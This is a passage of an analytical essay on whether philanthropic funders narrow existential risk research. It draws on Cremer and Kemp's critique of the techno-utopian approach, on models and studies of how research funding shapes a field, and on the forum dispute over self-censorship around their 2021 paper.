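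Ord's definition can't be applied until somebody says what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp think he has already done so implicitly. Ord dwells on expansion into space in the last chapter of *The Precipice*, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why a person who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industry abhorrent. One reader on the forum answered that nearly half the children in such a society would die. This is a strong reply to nostalgia for life before modern medicine, but it doesn't apply to the billion-year case, because people who make no further progress can keep the medicine they have.

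They also find Ord's plan circular. Under it, humanity must make itself safe before deciding what its potential is, but it can't tell which risks threaten its potential, or when it is safe, until it has decided. They grant that the problem is small for extinction, which almost everybody wants to avoid, but it grows when protecting one good future means giving up another. They prefer Bostrom's version in one respect, because he states his values openly and readers who don't share them can make allowances.

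Greaves suggests a way to soften the billion-year case. A catastrophe is an event, so if humanity just never settles space, no catastrophe has occurred. If a world government permanently banned research, the ban would be an event and could count as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had noticed in 2015 that Bostrom's definition makes every failure to reach the best possible future a catastrophe, and they too preferred to speak of events. The case therefore counts more heavily against Bostrom's typology than against the later definitions that some of his colleagues adopted.

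Cremer and Kemp would prefer to study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures. Their opponents partly agree. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" wherever that plainer term will do. But a field that studied only extinction would leave out permanent dictatorship, which many people with no interest in posthumans would count among the worst possible outcomes. Greaves adds that with a purely descriptive definition, people would agree on which events qualify but still disagree about how bad those events are.

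They disagree more sharply about vagueness. Cremer and Kemp complain that nobody has said how large or how likely a loss of potential must be before it counts. Greaves thinks the vagueness of α is fitting because the concept is vague. That is reasonable for a philosopher who wants to know what people mean, but risk analysts who need to reach the same result from the same evidence have more reason to complain.

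### Evidence that the approach dominates

Cremer and Kemp's main statistic is a comparison of citation counts. On 10 May 2021, Google Scholar showed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined. A 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which sorts risks by hazard, vulnerability and exposure, had 24. If this comparison is sound, it also suggests that the "third wave" of researchers Beard and Torres describe has produced work, but that this work has had little influence.

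The measure is rough, as Cremer and Kemp say themselves. Bostrom's two papers had been out for 19 and 8 years, and the rival paper for 3. Bostrom's averaged about 39 citations per paper per year and the rival about 8, which lowers the ratio from 44:1 to about 5:1. Scholars also cite a founding paper to define a term, sketch a subject's history or criticise the paper, and Cremer and Kemp's own citations of Bostrom would count towards his total. The rival paper is also not a very close alternative, since Liu and colleagues offered a different way to analyse risks, not a different account of what an existential risk is.

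Cremer and Kemp also point to the books that made the subject famous: *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. These books are better evidence of what newcomers read than of what researchers conclude. They may still affect funding, since donors read popular books too.

Other figures concern how unusual the approach is among people in general. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, so at most 23.6% of the philosophers surveyed could have favored it. But philosophers agree on no moral theory, so a field built on almost any single one would look unrepresentative by this test.

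The figures for transhumanism are less informative. In a 2007 survey answered by 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covered only people who had joined a transhumanist association. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that it is unknown how many others would accept some transhumanist ideas if asked.

The critics cite two studies of the public, and neither clearly supports them. Caviola and colleagues found that people support adding happy people to the world in some contexts but not others. Schubert and colleagues found that ordinary people's intuitions about extinction sometimes match specialists' arguments, depending heavily on how the question is asked. Few people probably hold all three positions at once, because the share who do can't exceed the share who hold the least popular one. But neither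 study surveyed existential risk researchers or their funders, and the critics' premise is about the funders.

### Does anybody hold all of it?

While the paper was in draft, some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist and that, if it did, it wasn't dominant. After publication, the forum's readers were divided. One of the paper's harsher critics thought it described the approach accurately. Another reader, who liked much of the paper, thought that most recent work on longtermism doesn't depend on total utilitarianism or on expansion into space.

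Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, a simplified picture of what many differing cases have in common. They compare it to capitalism, which we can talk about even though no two capitalist countries are alike. Not every text that draws on the approach accepts all of it, and each of their criticisms applies only to texts that use the part in question.

This is a legitimate way to describe a school of thought, but applying the label to a researcher doesn't show that they hold every view associated with it. A researcher who uses Ord's definition may or may not want to fill the galaxy with simulated minds, and a critic has to check. People often hold strong longtermism without the other two positions. Cremer accepts that this is possible in theory but says that in practice most longtermists work within the approach, judging by the futures they describe and the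 value they place on continued growth. She offers this as an impression and gives no count to support it.

### The quarrel over the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis"

The third belief, which allows for exceptional actions, is the most likely to alarm an outsider. Cremer and Kemp support that phrase by citing two works by Bostrom, one of which is the essay "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". In it, Bostrom considers the possibility that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, and argues that very intrusive policing and surveillance would then be among the few ways to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp write that the essay "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems".

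A forum commenter called this misleading. Bostrom puts the idea forward as a hypothesis and says he isn't sure it is true. He also warns at some length that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. The commenter thought a fair critic would have reported these reservations and then argued that they didn't go far enough.

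Cremer replied that what matters is who reads Bostrom and how they understand him, not whether he was speculating. Bostrom published the essay in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top, and presented the idea in a TED talk and on a popular podcast. He ended a version for the magazine *Aeon* by advising people with influence over policing or global governance to bear in mind that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilisation.

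The commenter is right about what Bostrom claimed. He argued that we would need surveillance if the world is a certain way, not that we do need it, and the essay's publicity doesn't change that. The paper includes a note saying that some will read the essay as speculation, but its main text drops the "if".

Cremer's reply is about the essay's effects, which are worth worrying about even if she and Kemp described its content badly. Readers who think the hypothesis is probably true will take the essay's conditional as advice, and another commenter believed that many of its supporters do think it probably true. At least one essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, says, as Cremer and Kemp do, that Bostrom argues for expanded state capacity and surveillance. A third commenter thought a few sentences on the dangers were far too little for an article with policy recommendations. This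 commenter wanted such texts to be either philosophy, with a warning against applying them, or policy analysis that includes the history of totalitarian surveillance.

The essay shows that the field's most cited author was willing to discuss extreme measures in front of policymakers. It provides no evidence about whether other researchers or any funder would support those measures, so it does not establish exceptional action as a shared doctrine.

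### Different ethics, similar priorities

Even if hardly anyone holds the whole approach, people with more ordinary values might want to fund the same work. A commenter on Cremer's post who recommends grants described a hypothetical person with no interest in transhumanism, who wants 8 billion unmodified people to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years and who gives future generations 1% of the weight of present ones. The commenter claimed that, for many practical purposes, this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

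The arithmetic supports the claim up to a point. If people live for 80 years, the 100,000 years contain 10 trillion lives. Weighted at 1% each, those lives count as 100 billion, which is 12.5 times the number of people alive today. Even someone who discounts future lives this heavily would therefore value the future more than the present. The two would count equally if that person lowered the weight to 0.08%, or if they kept the 1% weight but expected humanity to last only 8,000 years.

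Whether they would spend money the same way depends on what else it could buy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the foundation's earlier grants to GiveWell-recommended health charities, a little over $1 billion in ten years, have saved more than 100,000 lives. The table shows how much a similar sum spent on preventing extinction would have to lower the risk of immediate extinction to do as much good, if one simply counts lives.

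| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Cut in extinction risk worth 100,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 80,000 |
| Also future people at 1%, for 100,000 years | 108 billion | about 1 in 1 million |
| Future people at full weight, low estimate | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100 billion |

If a billion dollars can lower the risk by one in ten thousand, all three donors should spend it on that, whatever their ethics. If it can lower the risk by only one in ten million, the first two should buy bed nets while the third still pays for research on extinction. The donors agree on funding work against a large danger that money clearly reduces. They disagree when the case for funding rests on a tiny chance of affecting an enormous future, which is also when the evidence is usually weakest.

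People who agree that extinction should be prevented can also disagree about stagnation. Cremer and Kemp accept that most moral theories give some reason to prevent extinction, and they cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because people would go unborn. The forum post *existential risk is badly named* similarly argues that extinction would be a priority on most ethical views, but that how much effort to put into avoiding stagnation depends on one's idea of a desirable future. The donor in the commenter's example would be delighted by a billion years without progress. That donor would have much less reason than a techno-utopian to accept a technology that promised a path to the stars but carried a small risk of killing everyone.

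The example complicates the second premise, because a grant that several moral views support doesn't reveal which of them the funder holds. A foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety may be concerned about 10³⁸ simulated people or about the people alive now.

### What the funders believe

Cremer and Kemp offer little evidence about funders. Their one example is Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. They say his "Most Important Century" essays "strongly" echo the approach. They add that the approach resembles what two critics in 1995 named the Californian Ideology, a mixture of faith in technology and free-market economics that took hold in Silicon Valley, where much of the donors' money comes from. They list donations by Musk and Buterin and mention only Tallinn's part in founding CSER, but say nothing specific about what any of the three believes.

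Karnofsky's 2021 essays are relevant evidence, because a chief executive influences what a foundation funds. But he was one of two chief executives, the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna, and he has since left for Anthropic. The essays also can't show what the foundation's staff think in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's spending on global health suggests that the foundation as a whole does not follow strong longtermism. In July 2026, it raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. This is more than double the $418 million that GiveWell committed from all its donors in 2025 (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). It is also close to the total that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). The money pays for programs such as vaccinations in the Democratic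 Republic of the Congo and iron in Indian flour. Coefficient judges such grants by whether they save a year of healthy life for about $100. A donor who believed that any tiny cut in extinction risk was worth billions of lives would have trouble justifying these grants.

Coefficient calls the gift a one-off surge and says it is spending sooner mainly because it expects much more money for global health to arrive in the coming years. Its secondary reason is that if the world gets through the arrival of very powerful AI safely, it could become "massively richer" and need less aid, so the money does more good now. The foundation evidently takes seriously the idea that technology may soon transform the world, which resembles the factual side of the techno-utopian picture. But it concludes that it should spend more now on global health, including vaccines, which strong longtermism would not recommend.

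Part of the explanation is that Coefficient practises what it calls worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several reasonable views of what matters instead of giving everything to the one that currently seems best. Its leaders disagree on some of the details. Berger, the chief executive, thinks the GiveWell grants are a further form of diversification with modest value, while a colleague thinks the foundation's ordinary comparison of grants already captures the benefit. They also disagree about when to expect powerful AI.

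A critic can answer that this variety does little good for a researcher of existential risk, who can't apply to the global health budget. She applies to the part of Coefficient that funds work on AI and pandemics, and the staff there could share a single framework even if the foundation as a whole does not. The $1 billion shows that Coefficient is not techno-utopian throughout, but not what the people who would read her proposal believe.

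Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for funding that work don't depend on the full framework either. When it announced that it was urgently expanding its grants on AI and biosecurity, it said that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world isn't ready. Somebody who cares only about people alive today could say the same. So the funders may agree about which danger is most pressing without sharing a vision of the far future. The second premise, as stated at the outset, covers both kinds of agreement. There is better evidence that the funders share a belief about AI than that they share a vision of the far future, and the belief about AI alone could be enough to narrow what researchers study.

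Grants for work on disasters that humanity would survive could help tell the two apart. A famine that kills 800 million people and is followed by a full recovery is about 1/135 as bad as extinction for the donor in the second row of the table. For the donor in the third row, it is less than a ten-millionth as bad, and money spent on it falls under what Bostrom called "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". A funder with techno-utopian values should therefore give almost nothing to such work unless the disaster might lead to something worse, as Ord thinks it might. The small sums that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025 to risks other than AI and biosecurity are consistent with those values. They are also consistent with a funder who cares a good deal about famines and volcanoes but received few promising proposals. We can't tell which explanation is right from the grants it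 made without also seeing the proposals it turned down.

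## How dependence on a funder can narrow research

A funder with a firm view of AI can narrow research without telling anyone what to conclude, by turning down proposals it disagrees with or picking researchers who already share its view. Researchers may also copy its judgement, or keep quiet for fear of losing its money. The third premise of the funding argument is that researchers depend on funders enough for these behaviours to shape what they study. But each behaviour is easy to confuse with something harmless, usually an honest judgement of quality.

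### Four routes

A funder can narrow research most directly by rejecting a proposal or ending a grant because it dislikes the conclusions. A single refusal is poor evidence of this, because funders also refuse weak proposals. Stronger evidence would be a funder repeatedly favoring the conclusion it agreed with when proposals used the same methods and came from people with similar records. Another sign would be a grant that ended after a researcher's conclusions changed, even though the work had become no worse.

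A funder can also narrow a field by selecting people who already agree with it. This shifts the field's average opinion without changing any researcher's mind, whereas good arguments shift it by persuading individual researchers. To tell selection from persuasion, someone would have to record what researchers believed before their first grant. They would also have to compare successful applicants with equally qualified people whom the funder rejected, because a funder might answer that able researchers tend to reach its view.

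Research can narrow when researchers defer to a funder. It is often sensible to give weight to a large foundation's opinion, because it has more staff than most research centres and sees a lot of unpublished work. But if fifty researchers adopt that opinion, their agreement is still the result of one assessment. If a foundation revises an estimate and most of the field follows within months, with no new published evidence, most of the field was probably not making its own estimate. Smaller funders may also copy the foundation, since several of them have only one or two staff.

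Researchers may also censor themselves, keeping a view private because they fear that voicing it would lose them funding. Cremer reported fears of this kind among existential risk researchers. The funder might not know, and might even have welcomed the criticism. A gap between what people say under their own names and what they say anonymously would be evidence of self-censorship, since someone who dropped an idea because it was wrong should reject it in an anonymous survey too.

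### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Selection is the hardest route to notice because nobody has to do anything improper. Holman and Bruner (2017) illustrate it in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with a disaster in heart medicine. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks. He warned that the drugs used to suppress them could be dangerous, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged the drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular. Testing for a regular heartbeat took days or weeks, while studying survival took years and cost far more.

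Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. With the companies' money, these researchers published a great deal and became influential, and counting irregular heartbeats became the standard method even among people with no industry funding. Morganroth had held the same views before he took the money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

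Winkle's experience is a clear example of refusal. After he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. His standards had risen, so the companies are unlikely to have cancelled because they thought his work was poor.

Conflicts of interest were present throughout, and a sceptic could say that the money had unconsciously swayed everyone who took it. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer model in which that can't happen. It works as follows:

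1. Twenty researchers choose between two options, A and B. Here A is leaving the patient untreated and B is the drug. A succeeds 50% of the time and B only 45%, but the researchers don't know this.
2. In each round, every researcher tries the option they think better, at first between 50 and 100 times. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
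3. Researchers measure success differently, so the drug might appear to work 49% of the time by one person's method and 42% by another's. The apparent rates vary randomly around the true ones, and the variance of that distribution stands for how diverse the methods are.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement starts with random beliefs and learns a method from someone already there. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be the teacher.
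5. A company that sells the drug pays for extra trials by every researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.

In Holman and Bruner's model, a company's money does not change how anyone reasons, but funded researchers produce more of the data everyone learns from and train more of the newcomers, who then qualify for the same funding. Even a small amount of money made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts did more damage. If all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to favour, so it could not select among them.

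In a simplified calculation, 20 researchers each run 75 trials a round, and 5 of them use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. Without funding, chance alone eventually spreads that method to the whole community 25% of the time. If the company pays for 20 extra trials by each researcher who uses the method, the figure rises to 68%, and with 100 extra trials it rises to 98%.

Even with no company involved, communities in the model with more diverse methods were less likely to settle on the better option, which is awkward for people who want more variety. Methods in this model differ only in how they distort the results, so variety adds error and no insight. This may not be a fair picture of variety in research.

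Holman and Bruner also added to their model a public agency that supports researchers who run more than 75 trials a round. If the agency counted trials that the company had paid for, its funding made the bias worse, because the company's favourites qualified more easily and then received money from both. If it ignored those trials, the community did significantly better. So a new philanthropist who judges applicants by the publications and staff that an older funder paid for may reinforce the older funder's choices.

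Two studies of funding systems suggest that this is a practical worry. Katz and Matter (2017) found that American biomedical researchers who start near the top in funding tend to stay there. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that research money in Denmark goes disproportionately to a small elite and a narrow set of topics, even though the country has several funders. The causes they consider likely include funders' overlapping priorities, similar ideas of excellence and lack of coordination.

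### A funder who wants the truth

Much of the model does not depend on the funder's motive, so it can apply to a philanthropist who wants to prevent human extinction, even though his aims differ from those of a company selling a drug. The company's only rule in the model is to fund people whose methods make its drug look good. A philanthropist who sincerely believes in the drug might follow the same rule, because those methods would seem accurate to him.

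Money may also influence newcomers more in existential risk research than in the model. Donors pay for training programmes and whole centres, and a researcher they turn down may leave the field, whereas an unfunded researcher in the model carries on at her normal pace.

Holman and Bruner assume that the company's drug is the worse option, but we can't assume that the funders of existential risk research are wrong. Selection amplifies a funder's opinion whether it is right or wrong, so if the philanthropists who made AI their priority were correct, the same process could have brought the field to the truth sooner. The model therefore can't establish that funding has made existential risk research less accurate. It does give a reason not to treat the field's agreement with its funders as independent evidence that the funders are right.

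Philanthropists can also change their minds, while the company in the model never does. This safeguard depends on whose advice they take. A philanthropist who consults mainly the researchers he has selected will hear his own opinion more often than the evidence warrants.

The cardiologists eventually discovered their mistake because they could run a trial and count the deaths. Many of the researchers who led that trial had taken industry money, so funding had not made them unwilling to test their beliefs. Researchers can test some claims about AI, such as whether a training method makes present systems more reliable, but they can't run a trial to check an estimate of the chance that a future system kills everyone. A mistaken consensus on a question like that could last much longer than the one in cardiology, even among people just as honest.

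### Evidence from other sciences

The deaths of eminent scientists offer a rough substitute for an experiment nobody has run, in which large funders are removed from fields at random. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which those scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading figures had lived, which controls for changes that affected biomedicine as a whole.

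After a scientist's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield than the comparison would predict. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, and their additional papers made up for the loss within five years. Most of these people were new to the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work. The increase in their output was largest, at about 38%, among papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations.

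The eminent scientists had rarely kept anyone out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American public funder of medical research, and another three were journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous rival.

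The scientists' collaborators may have done more to control entry. In subfields that had lost an especially eminent figure, outsiders' output rose by about 14% if few or none of that person's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but did not measurably rise if more of them had. This is only a correlation, since subfields where more collaborators sat on panels may differ from the others in many ways.

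If existential risk research works similarly, the people with the missing ideas may never have entered the field, and a survey of current researchers would miss them, however candid the answers. The 8.6% should not be read as an estimate of the effect of a less dominant funder, because public grants were still available after a scientist died, whereas a foundation that leaves the field withdraws its money. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, because they had moved from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusion, and suggest that gatekeeping might even help a new field by letting its members build on shared assumptions, which is plausible for existential risk research because the field is young.

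A larger body of research compares giving a lot of money to a few scientists with giving a little to many. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Nineteen of these measured how scientific results varied with grant size, mostly by counting publications or citations. In seventeen, larger grants brought no better results, worse results, or diminishing gains beyond some point. The other two found benefits from larger grants but did not check whether those benefits diminished. At one American institute, extra money brought only modest gains once a laboratory had about $250,000 to $300,000, and laboratories with more than about $750,000 produced less.

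These studies are a reason for a foundation to give smaller grants to more people. They are much weaker evidence on how many foundations a field needs, because a single foundation could fund a thousand people who all agree with it. Only two studies in the review come close to addressing that question. One, on six smaller European countries, found that papers acknowledging a greater variety of funders were cited more. The other, on journals in seven scientific and medical disciplines, found that the number of funders predicted citations only weakly. Citations are also a poor measure here, since a field in which everyone agrees may cite its own work heavily. Aagaard and colleagues warn that such indicators may be biased against novelty, and that most of the evidence comes from North America and from biomedicine.

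### Good Ventures leaves several areas

The clearest case close to existential risk research began in June 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, announced that it would leave a handful of sub-areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grants. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near term. Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. He said his staff had hoped to explore research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

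Groups working on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates lost Moskovitz's support, as did Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Moskovitz explained in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that grants could use up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He declined to list the individual funding decisions because he expected critics to use the details against him.

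Critics, including Lightcone head Oliver Habryka, thought the foundation was avoiding work that might embarrass it, however good the work was. Moskovitz's defenders could point out that he and Tuna were giving away their own money and still funding most of what they had funded before. Both views can be right, since a donor may be entitled to make a decision that leaves a field with a problem. Berger himself described such heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk.

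The withdrawal is unusually good evidence for the third premise because Moskovitz gave reasons for it other than quality. Professional grantmakers had wanted to look further into a subject, but the donors did not, and the donors' preference prevailed. If Todd was right that organisations in the excluded categories faced a higher bar, other funders could make up only part of the loss.

This case is weaker evidence that donors impose a techno-utopian view. Someone who hopes for 10³⁸ simulated people has an obvious reason to care whether simulated people can feel anything, so a techno-utopian funder should have been keen to support research on digital minds. Good Ventures narrowed the field because certain grants burdened its founders personally, and a donor with quite different beliefs about the future might have done the same.

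Moskovitz did not publish a list, so grantees had to guess which subjects he would refuse to fund. An organisation that guesses cautiously will avoid more subjects than the donor objects to, and the donor will not learn about the proposals the organisation never sends. A refusal affecting less than 5% of a foundation's grants could therefore lead to self-censorship well beyond those grants, though nobody has measured whether it did.

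The cases since then are harder to interpret. Coefficient refused to fund PauseAI US, but its motive remains unclear. In July 2026 the adviser who called for rivals to Coefficient also recalled strategy meetings in which organisations had asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. That may be self-censorship or ordinary prudence, since most organisations consider what the people who pay them want. To tell which, one would need to know whether the organisations dropped ideas they still believed were good.

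Good Ventures has since relaxed its exclusion of right-of-centre work on AI policy, but the change helps only organisations that survived the exclusion and people who still want to start one.

### Poor work and unwelcome work

The obvious objection to much of this is that funders are supposed to be selective. In the forum discussion of Cremer and Kemp's paper, one commenter argued that anyone who consistently makes bad arguments should eventually lose funding. The commenter also thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of those arguments if believing them would cause harm. Funders who guaranteed critics a share of scarce money, for fear that a refusal would look like censorship, would reward poor work.

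Another commenter replied that funding should not depend on agreement with the funder. A third found this strange, because an animal rights foundation can surely prefer applicants who care about animals. The reply to that example is that a foundation may begin by asking only that its researchers accept that animals matter morally. Because it can't measure this directly, its staff form an impression of each applicant over time. They may come to favour people who also share the foundation's view of what should be done, for example that farms should treat animals better rather than close.

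The same shift can happen in AI safety. A foundation that wants to reduce the danger from AI can reasonably expect applicants to think the danger is worth studying. If it also prefers applicants who believe the remedy is technical research rather than a halt to development, it is selecting for a conclusion. Its staff may not notice the difference, because an argument for a halt will strike them as overlooking something important. The commenter who defended selective funding conceded that people inside a school of thought find it hard to tell bad criticism from criticism of the school.

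One way to check whether a funder rejects work because of its conclusions is to see whether it applies the same standard to work it agrees with. Cremer and Kemp complained that readers demanded far more proof from them than from advocates of differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If reviewers reject one paper for a missing citation but forgive the same omission in another, the citation is not their real objection. A foundation could test itself by giving different reviewers two versions of a proposal that differ only in the expected conclusion. It could also ask people who reject its framework to score a sample of the work it turned down. These critics have biases too, so their scores would be most informative when they rated a proposal highly despite also disliking its conclusions.

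Funders are right to refuse some research even when it is excellent. One commenter gave the example of research into which biological weapons would be most likely to kill everyone. This reason for refusing applies to instructions that someone could use to cause harm, but not to every opinion a funder considers dangerous. Several commenters accepted that funders should refuse bad work but were alarmed at the idea that funders should keep wrong ideas from spreading. They wanted people to answer such ideas with arguments.

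Refusing to fund an idea differs from suppressing it as long as the author can apply elsewhere. When one funder dominates, that difference shrinks, and a refusal also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a funder refuses 30% of the good ones and 90% of the poor ones. A refused proposal still has a 25% chance of being good. If three such funders judge it independently and all refuse, the chance falls below 4%, and the author has a strong reason to reconsider. If the second and third funders copied the first, the chance stays at 25% because their refusals add no information.

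## The dispute over the 2021 paper and the fear of offending funders

The best-known evidence that existential risk researchers censor themselves is Cremer's forum post about how she and Kemp got *Democratising Risk* into print. The post drew more than 300 comments, some from people who decide on grants. Cremer did not publish the emails or the reviewers' notes with it, so outsiders have to judge her testimony by its details and by what others have said since.

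### Cremer's account

According to Cremer, she and Kemp released version 28 of the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, about half of them chosen because the pair expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers said that the movement already welcomed criticism and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist. Cremer wrote that these same people, often senior scholars, then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. They told her and Kemp in private that critics of effective altruism's central figures might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was warranted.

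She heard the warnings herself, so her account of what people said is first-hand. The number of drafts and reviewers also rests on her word, but checking the files would settle it. Her explanation of why the scholars opposed publication is partly inference, since people who fear for their funding may also oppose a paper because they think it is bad. She was guessing about whether Open Philanthropy would have punished anybody, and she presented it as a guess.

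Cremer also wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Her impression was based on twenty-odd people. Committed members of the movement are the most likely to be sceptical of such a paper, so she and Kemp may have produced part of the pattern by recruiting sceptics.

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay for the news site Vox, Cremer described the opposition again. Some members of the movement thought that the institutions where she and Kemp worked might vanish, and that the paper could prevent vital donations. The first worry is about jobs, but the second may be about the people those donations would have helped, and someone with a secure salary could share it. Since either worry could lead someone to advise against publishing, such advice does not prove that the person giving it feared for their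 own income.

Several readers wanted to know more about what had happened. Rubi J. Hudson, whose criticism of the paper was among the most upvoted comments, asked what it meant that people had "tried to prevent" publication, and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Aaron Gertler was also unsure what the phrase meant. He pointed out that authors who ask for a critique should expect to get one, and complained that many people slide from saying such concerns could be real to saying they are. He agreed that it would be a problem if anyone had opposed writing the paper at all.

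The phrase could cover a friend's advice to wait or a director's threat to someone's job. Cremer's reply to Hudson addressed the criticism of the paper but did not clarify what the phrase meant. She later explained, under her forum name CarlaZoeC, that she refused to name people because she wanted a debate about incentives, not individuals. That was considerate, but it also means that nobody she had in mind can give another version of events.

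Commenters gave Cremer's account some support, though little of it concerned money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Cremer named as a reviewer who had called the paper polemical, confirmed in the thread that he had seen a draft. Nothing in their exchange connects him with an attempt to stop publication. Another commenter, who had dealt with professional risk managers and counterterrorism staff, said that Cremer's story matched their own experience. They had tried to tell people in the movement that it thought about risk badly, and had mostly received downvotes. This is a report of being ignored rather than of a threat to funding.

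### The funders' replies

Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, replied while on holiday, after skimming the paper. He said he was sorry for what the authors had gone through and was excited to fund critical work on the ideas of effective altruism and longtermism, or on the practical conclusions people drew from them. He gave an email address for suggestions and promised to try to consider them by the end of January.

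A grantmaker whom others in the thread called Nick, apparently Nick Beckstead, wrote that such criticism would not count as "a black mark" against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Beckstead had moved to Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to another commenter, had recently become head of the FTX Foundation. Someone answering for Open Philanthropy agreed and was glad the authors had published. This person added that whoever had told the authors that funders would be upset did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, was also interested in paying for critiques.

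The commenter who had imagined a donor with no interest in transhumanism also recommended grants, and went further than the others by saying that well-argued criticism of orthodoxy would count strongly in an applicant's favour. The paper had already made this commenter less inclined to treat technological development as inevitable and keener on research into how people could influence it.

Cremer thanked the funders for replying publicly, since anyone can quote their replies if they later act differently. But each promise had limits. Beckstead spoke only for his own decisions, and if he was running the FTX Foundation by then, the money he controlled was gone within a year. MacAskill offered to pay for criticism of ideas and their practical conclusions, which doesn't obviously include criticism of who controls the money, a main complaint of Cremer's post. The grant recommender required that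 criticism be well argued, but a funder who dislikes a conclusion may be slow to recognize a good argument for it.

Cremer says that she later discussed a list of reforms with MacAskill, that he told her he was busy and would forward them to his team, and that nobody got back to her. MacAskill may remember this differently, and not pursuing a proposal is different from penalizing someone for making it. Still, the episode might discourage a junior researcher who is deciding whether criticism is worth the trouble.

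One anonymous user was not convinced by the assurances and said that disagreeing openly would probably destroy any chance of a job or grant from the movement's organisations. A moderator had warned this user about insulting others in the thread, so the user may have had another reason to stay anonymous. Other forum members have said that taking controversial positions under their own names helped their careers.

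In a side dispute about mental health, a critic and a funder saw the same refusal very differently. The philosopher Michael Plant had been telling GiveWell since 2015 that it should take people's own reports of their happiness more seriously. Until 2021, he wrote, its staff more or less dismissed him, with vague objections that changed from one meeting to the next. People kept asking him what GiveWell thought, but it had published no clear objection for him to rebut. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff answered that he had investigated the subject in 2015 and found major problems in the research, including poorly tested measures and unconvincing trials. He had moved on without publishing anything except some notes of conversations.

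So one of the two funders had an honest disagreement that few people outside knew about. This does not answer Plant's main complaint, which was about GiveWell. But the case suggests how fear can spread without anyone intending it. As with Good Ventures' unpublished exclusions, applicants had to guess whether the funder disliked the evidence or disliked people like them.

### Faults in the paper

Cremer's story is much less alarming if the reviewers resisted the paper only because it was bad, and Hudson thought it was bad. He thought it tried to cover too much and asserted that there was a case against the techno-utopian approach without making it, sometimes based on one or two citations. For example, Cremer and Kemp wrote that it was unclear why speeding up some technologies and slowing others should be more feasible than simply banning the dangerous ones. Hudson found it hard to believe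 that none of their 20 reviewers had offered a reason. Hudson also complained that they recommended democratic control of risk without discussing how a democracy could represent people not yet born.

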